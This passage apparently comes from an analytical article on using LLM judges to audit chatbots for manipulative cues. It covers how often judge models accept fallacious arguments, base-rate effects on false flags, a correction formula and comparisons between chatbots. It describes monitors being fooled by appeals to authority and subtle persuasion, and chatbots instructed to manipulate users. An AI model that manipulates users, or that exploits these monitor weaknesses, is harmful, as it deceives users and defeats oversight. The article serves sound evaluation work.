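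On one of the four sets of questions, DeepSeek-V3 avoided the false answer in 90 per cent of cases after three rounds. GPT-4 did so in 71 per cent of cases, and the smallest Llama 3.1 model in 45 per cent. GPT-4 was especially weak against appeals to authority, resisting only 39 per cent of them. The largest Llama 3.1 model resisted only 19 per cent of arguments that used a word in two different senses. All these models are old, and larger versions of Llama did better than smaller ones, so these figures are not an estimate of how well current judges would do.

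LoFa also can't show that the fallacies alone persuaded the models. The arguments mixed invented facts with true ones, and a model that accepts an invented measurement may be reasoning correctly from bad evidence. The second step removed only models that would believe a false claim stated without support, so the remaining group could still include models that would believe one backed by fabricated evidence.

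How much this weakness affects an audit depends on what the judge has to do. A judge can mark "the offer ends tonight" as time pressure without having an opinion on whether Somnavel works. But a judge that scores the chatbot's answers to critical questions has to decide whether they are good enough. If the chatbot replies that a famous professor also recommends Somnavel, a judge with GPT-4's deference to authority might well award full marks.

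### When most flags are false

When manipulative cues are rare, even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose 5 per cent of a chatbot's replies contain such a cue, and the judge catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other replies. In 2,000 replies, it would flag 90 correctly and 95 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
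| Contains a cue | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Contains no cue | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| All replies | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

Only 90 of the judge's 185 flags are right, or about 49 per cent. It flags 9.25 per cent of replies, nearly twice the share that contain a cue. This happens because so many replies contain no cue. The judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of those 1,900 replies, or 95, and correctly flags 90 per cent of the 100 that do contain one, or 90. Its flags are therefore least reliable when the chatbot rarely uses cues. If 30 per cent of replies contained a cue, about 89 per cent of the same judge's flags would be right.

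Checking for several cues raises the chance of a false accusation. Suppose a judge checks every reply for eight cues separately and wrongly finds each cue in 1 per cent of the replies that don't contain it. If those errors are independent, the judge will find at least one cue in 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 per cent, of replies that contain none. That is close to the 8.8 per cent of replies in which DeepMind's judge found a cue when nobody had told Gemini to manipulate. The judge's actual error rate may be much lower than in this example, but without an estimate of it, a low cue rate is hard to interpret. The error rate may also differ between the three subjects that Akbulut and colleagues studied, so an estimate for one may not hold for the others.

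An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total. If r is the reported rate, s the share of real cues that the judge catches and f the share of innocent replies that it flags, then:

true rate = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5 per cent. To estimate s and f, people have to label a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. A sample of 500 would give a rough estimate of f, but only about 25 of those replies would contain a cue, so the estimate of s could easily be wrong by 12 percentage points. Checking only the flagged replies takes less work, but it doesn't reveal how many cues the judge missed.

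The correction makes the total more accurate but doesn't show which of the 185 flags are false. Someone has to read a flagged reply before criticizing the chatbot for it, preferably mixed in with unflagged replies so that the reader doesn't assume the flag is right. 185 flagged replies are few enough to check this way.

### Comparing two chatbots

Supporters of labelling can answer much of this criticism, because even a flawed judge can show whether one chatbot uses more manipulative cues than another, or whether a new version is worse than the old one, which is often what an auditor wants to know. If cues appear in 5 per cent of the first chatbot's replies and 10 per cent of the second's, the judge in the example would flag 9.25 and 13.5 per cent. Both figures are too high, and the second chatbot no longer looks twice as bad as the first, but the order is right. Nor could a constant rate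 of false flags explain why DeepMind's judge found cues so much more often when the researchers told Gemini to use them.

This argument holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for both chatbots. The rates may differ, because Persuaficial found that detectors miss more when the persuasion is subtle. Suppose the second chatbot uses cues in 7 per cent of its replies, but so subtly that the judge catches only 60 per cent of them. If the judge still wrongly flags 5 per cent of the replies without cues, it would report 8.85 per cent, and the second chatbot would appear to manipulate less than the first. To rule this out, the auditor needs a separate human-labelled sample from each chatbot, large enough to show whether the judge misses a larger share of cues in one than in the other.
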